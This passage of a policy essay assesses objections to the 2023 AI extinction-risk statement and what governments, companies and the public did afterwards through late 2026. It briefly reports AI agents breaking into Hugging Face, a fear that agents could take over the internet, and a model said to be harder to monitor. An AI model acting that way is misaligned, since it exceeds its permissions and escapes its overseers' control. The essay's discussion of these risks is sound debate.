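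Gary Marcus now makes the objection too, although he signed the Pause Letter. In September 2026, he wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that AI already causes harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made the situation worse.

When the Statement came out, Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring present harms would be reckless too. His reply disputes premise 2, since attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. Price agreed that regulators have to deal with both present harms and extinction risk, but he conceded that time and money are finite. Evidence is therefore needed to determine whether talk of extinction displaces other concerns.

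Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran Study 1 in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

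Participants were split into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines, which were real, in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

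The table shows by how many points on the scale the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The figure in brackets is the adjusted p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
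| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
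| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks without making them consistently less worried about immediate ones. In Study 1, the headlines raised concern about both. In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One result favours the distraction objection. In Study 2, people who read about existential risks expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its uncorrected p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect in that study was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, so any distraction of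 this kind is probably small.

The experiments cannot show what happens to the agendas of governments and funders. A survey participant can freely give two dangers high ratings, but a parliament has limited hours, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on one project can't spend it on another. Reading a few headlines once also differs from following years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was suitably careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

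Swoboda and colleagues looked at agendas more directly and noted that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Google searches for AI ethics grew or held steady as concern about extinction rose, and AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. Constantin pointed out that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists disinformation and major accidents alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves.

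This makes wholesale displacement very unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Ethics organisations might have received more money if nobody had talked about extinction, and no study has measured that. The British government's emphasis on existential risk at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is at least one plausible case of displacement. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis by arguing that international meetings usually deal with global problems, but biased software is also a problem in many countries. Risto Uuk, one of those colleagues, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Pause Letter, so he has a stake in the debate.

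The Statement may not have held enough public attention to crowd out much else. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the Statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. In their test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. They want to mobilise the public against AI risks, including extinction, so this result did not suit campaigners like them. But their data predate Coxon's post, and public attention to extinction may now be high enough for the objection to matter more.

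### Self-interest

The last objection is about the people who signed:

1. Company heads gain from extinction warnings, which make their products seem powerful and can lead to rules that burden their rivals.
2. They signed the Statement for those gains.
3. People should not trust a warning that someone gives for gain.
4. So people should not trust the Statement.

Lazar and colleagues warned in 2023 against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". In SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023), Ng accused large companies of creating fear because they don't want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. A licence requirement could hurt small developers most, since a large company can easily pay for lawyers and safety tests. Elon Musk answered that the danger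 came from supercomputers costing billions, not from a start-up in a garage. If a law applied only to systems on that scale, most of the burden would fall on large companies. Whether premise 1 holds therefore depends on the rules, and the Statement doesn't propose any.

Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which does not fit a conspiracy of large technology companies. Most of the early signatories did not work for the big AI companies either, so they had no such business to protect.

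The presence of professors among the signatories does less to answer the objection about motives than it seems to. Ng wrote in The Batch that individuals can turn attention into speaking fees and that non-profits can raise money to fight dangers they have "conjured", though he did not doubt that many worried people were sincere. Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender complained in Scientific American that too much AI research comes from companies or from academic groups with disproportionate industry funding. And even if every professor on the list had pure motives, that would not be evidence about Altman's motives.

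Premise 2 is hard to check because it is about what executives privately think, and their critics disagree about it. Ng said in September 2026 that the industry was again stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation. LeCun, speaking to Forlini, called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" and Amodei "completely deluded". If LeCun is right, Amodei believes his own warnings, and Ng's explanation does not fit him. Constantin reported that her publication had looked into the wave of warnings after Coxon's resignation and found imitation but no sign of coordination.

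The critics also have financial interests. LeCun runs an AI company, and Ng has a stake in AI start-ups and teaches courses on building with AI, so strict regulation could cost both of them money. This doesn't make their claims wrong, but it is a reason to check those claims carefully, as it is with Altman's.

The larger problem is the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. Whether AI could cause extinction does not depend on what anyone hoped to gain by signing. Signatories' motives matter only when their signatures are used as evidence. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. If Ball is right, and an executive would have signed whether or not he believed the statement, his signature is not evidence for or against the risk. The other signatures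 would still be as strong evidence as before.

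## Whether governments and signatories acted on it

Governments that treat a danger as a global priority spend public money on it, set up institutions, pass binding rules and make agreements with one another. They have done all of this for nuclear weapons and pandemics. For AI, they have begun to spend money, set up institutions and pass rules, but their agreements with one another are still mostly declarations.

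| | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics | Severe AI risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public money | Over €400 million a year for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | About $2.1 billion a year for the World Health Organization (WHO), for all its work | £100 million to start Britain's AI safety institute, up to $10 million for the American one in 2024 |
| Main institution | The IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites | The WHO | National institutes that test AI models, mostly with the companies' consent |
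| Binding rules | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | International Health Regulations, which cover nearly every country | The EU's AI Act and a few American state laws |
| Reporting of emergencies | A 1986 convention on nuclear accidents | Within 24 hours of assessing a possible international emergency | Within 15 days for most critical incidents in California |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the nuclear system took decades to build. Three and a half years after Hiroshima there was no IAEA and no treaty, and an American plan for international control of atomic energy had already failed. International cooperation on nuclear weapons and pandemics has also weakened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and the United States left the WHO a month earlier.

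### Governments

Politicians noticed the Statement at once. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared it and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary, who had laughed at a question about extinction that spring, now said the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that scientists and experts were "declaring AI an existential threat to humanity". MIRI's *The Problem* quotes this remark in its case for halting AI development.

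Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, went furthest. In her State of the Union speech on 13 September 2023, she read the statement in full to the European Parliament and proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one that assesses climate science. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI two years later, but many others had also asked for one.

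The Statement's effect on government action is harder to show. Britain had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023. On 24 May, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and his office mentioned "existential threats" in its published account of the meeting. The Statement came out six days later, and Sunak announced an international AI safety summit the week after that. The Statement may have helped him argue for a summit, but the company heads had already raised their concerns with him in person.

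At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction and was not binding. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the same time, and several other countries followed.

The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the evidence and has the support of dozens of governments. Its 2025 edition cites the Statement. Bengio, a signatory, chairs the report, so the citation is poor evidence that the Statement had persuaded anyone new.

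Some of this was soon undone. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and later that year the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. Binding rules nevertheless increased. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. But the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and legislators were already adding rules for such models before the Statement. After its governor vetoed the 2024 bill, California passed a narrower law, SB 53. It covers catastrophes far smaller than extinction, including those that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

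The American government now prefers voluntary promises. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026 that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as telling the companies to police themselves.

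Three international proposals followed in November 2026:

- **The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.** Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, noted that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
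- **A UN framework.** Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).
- **The "Manchester Compact".** Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Britain will pursue the compact when it chairs the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

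Only the Paris Call has any signatures, and the two countries that matter most have not signed it. The White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a smaller step that may prove more useful. Amodei (2026) welcomed the move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963, years before they agreed to limit their arsenals.

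The activity of autumn 2026 came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Coxon resigned. Those events explain it better than the 2023 statement does.

### The public

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,407 US adults about the Statement on 2 and 3 June 2023 and weighted the answers to match the population. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023) estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the Statement and 26% disagreed.

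About 68% of the same people said they worried at most a little about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Half put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15% or more, although the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who really expected a 15% chance of extinction would probably worry more than a little.

Survey respondents could also agree with the Statement without saying what they would give up to reduce the risk, although a "global priority" has to compete with hospitals and schools. This may explain why a majority agreed with it even though Trippenbach and colleagues later found extinction to be the least effective theme for mobilising people.

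Interest rose sharply in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, attribute this to Coxon's post and to the company heads who then called for a slowdown. Both could have raised interest even if nobody had heard of the Statement.

### Why the company heads did not stop

Critics say that people who believed they might be helping to cause human extinction would stop. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, described the AI companies as "full speed ahead, even as they practically beg for regulation or a global pause". Most signatories don't build frontier AI, so the criticism is aimed at those who do, such as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. They have three main replies.

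One argument against slowing down is that the probability of extinction is low and the benefits of AI are large. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so delay would also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die each year, and if AI could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the probability of extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Amodei puts the danger at 25% and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce it, so by his own figures the argument supports slowing down. It could work for someone with a much lower estimate, but Altman and Hassabis have not given a number. The people who would die have also not agreed to the risk.

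A company head can believe the warning and still see little point in stopping alone, because a rival would build the system anyway. Suppose three companies are equally close to building a system with a 10% chance of causing extinction. If one stops, the other two carry on and the risk stays near 10%, whereas it falls to almost nothing if all three stop. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

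This is a good reason not to stop alone, but it is also a reason to push hard for a joint stop. Each company is also a rival to the others, so by racing it gives them the same excuse. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he did not think Anthropic's proposal was genuine. Amodei's later essay gives him some support, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause would be undesirable even when everyone joined it, rivals are not the main obstacle.

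Amodei argues that it is better to have careful people at the front, and he calls his version of this argument the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

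The history of the field is a serious problem for this reply. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer counterweight to Google, which owned DeepMind. Amodei and others then left OpenAI to found Anthropic, partly over safety. Each new company was meant to make the race safer but also added a competitor. Amodei claims that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but this is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the company.

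### What the signatories did next

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible for this research after both team leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

California's vetoed 2024 bill was a clearer test, because it would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut those models down. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI and Google opposed it even though its requirements were modest, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Amodei first asked for changes that weakened the bill, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". In another essay, he wrote that safety advocates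 had kept their requests modest because few policymakers would accept more while AI still looked like an ordinary technology.

In 2025, Hinton and Bengio also signed two open letters whose initial signatories did not include Altman, Amodei or Hassabis. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow. In October, a letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed safely and strong public support for doing so.

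Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more freedom than one might expect. Some of them, including Hubinger, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as did Krueger. With less than a month until the call's deadline, governments are far from the agreement it asked for.

### September 2026

Coxon's warning carried some weight because it cost him money. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the American government's AI institute, backed him, seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Hinton gave a similar warning on the BBC. A senior Pentagon official rejected the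 warning as a "doom loop".

Current staff also agreed with Coxon. Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that more senior employees were generally more worried. His colleague Drake Thomas said he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would really do so once Anthropic sold shares to the public. The question is fair, but one employee giving up his shares would not improve anyone's chances by 1%.

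Amodei called for a slowdown a few days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and after the Hugging Face break-in he feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
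2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to check compliance.

He specified that "pacing" does not mean halting. He also defended his earlier opposition to a pause, arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. This is plausible for technical research, but governments could have used a pause to write laws and train inspectors.

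Altman agreed that weekend that companies should coordinate without waiting for legislation. He wrote that development should not stop, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). OpenAI had said in June that no one company should decide the pace of AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 23 September, the CEOs of OpenAI and Anthropic urged world leaders at the United Nations to work together before AI outpaced humanity's ability to control it, according to Compton and Lachter's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (2026).

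Some things did change at their companies. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups in November. It may have been following Anthropic's example, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" would predict, but the White House accord had also called for outside evaluators in the meantime. Altman postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". In November, Amodei proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

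The race continued. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra around the time of Altman's remark, and Hiscott and Hendrycks noted concerns that the model was harder to monitor for bad behaviour. OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, three thousand times what Congress had allowed the American safety institute in 2024. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

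Anthropic also continues to give more of its research to AI, the trend that worries Amodei most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this is speeding up the company's work. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that when the New York City Council held a hearing in October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not say how big the risk was. Altman has not said how fast OpenAI could go if it did not hold back, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has slowed down.
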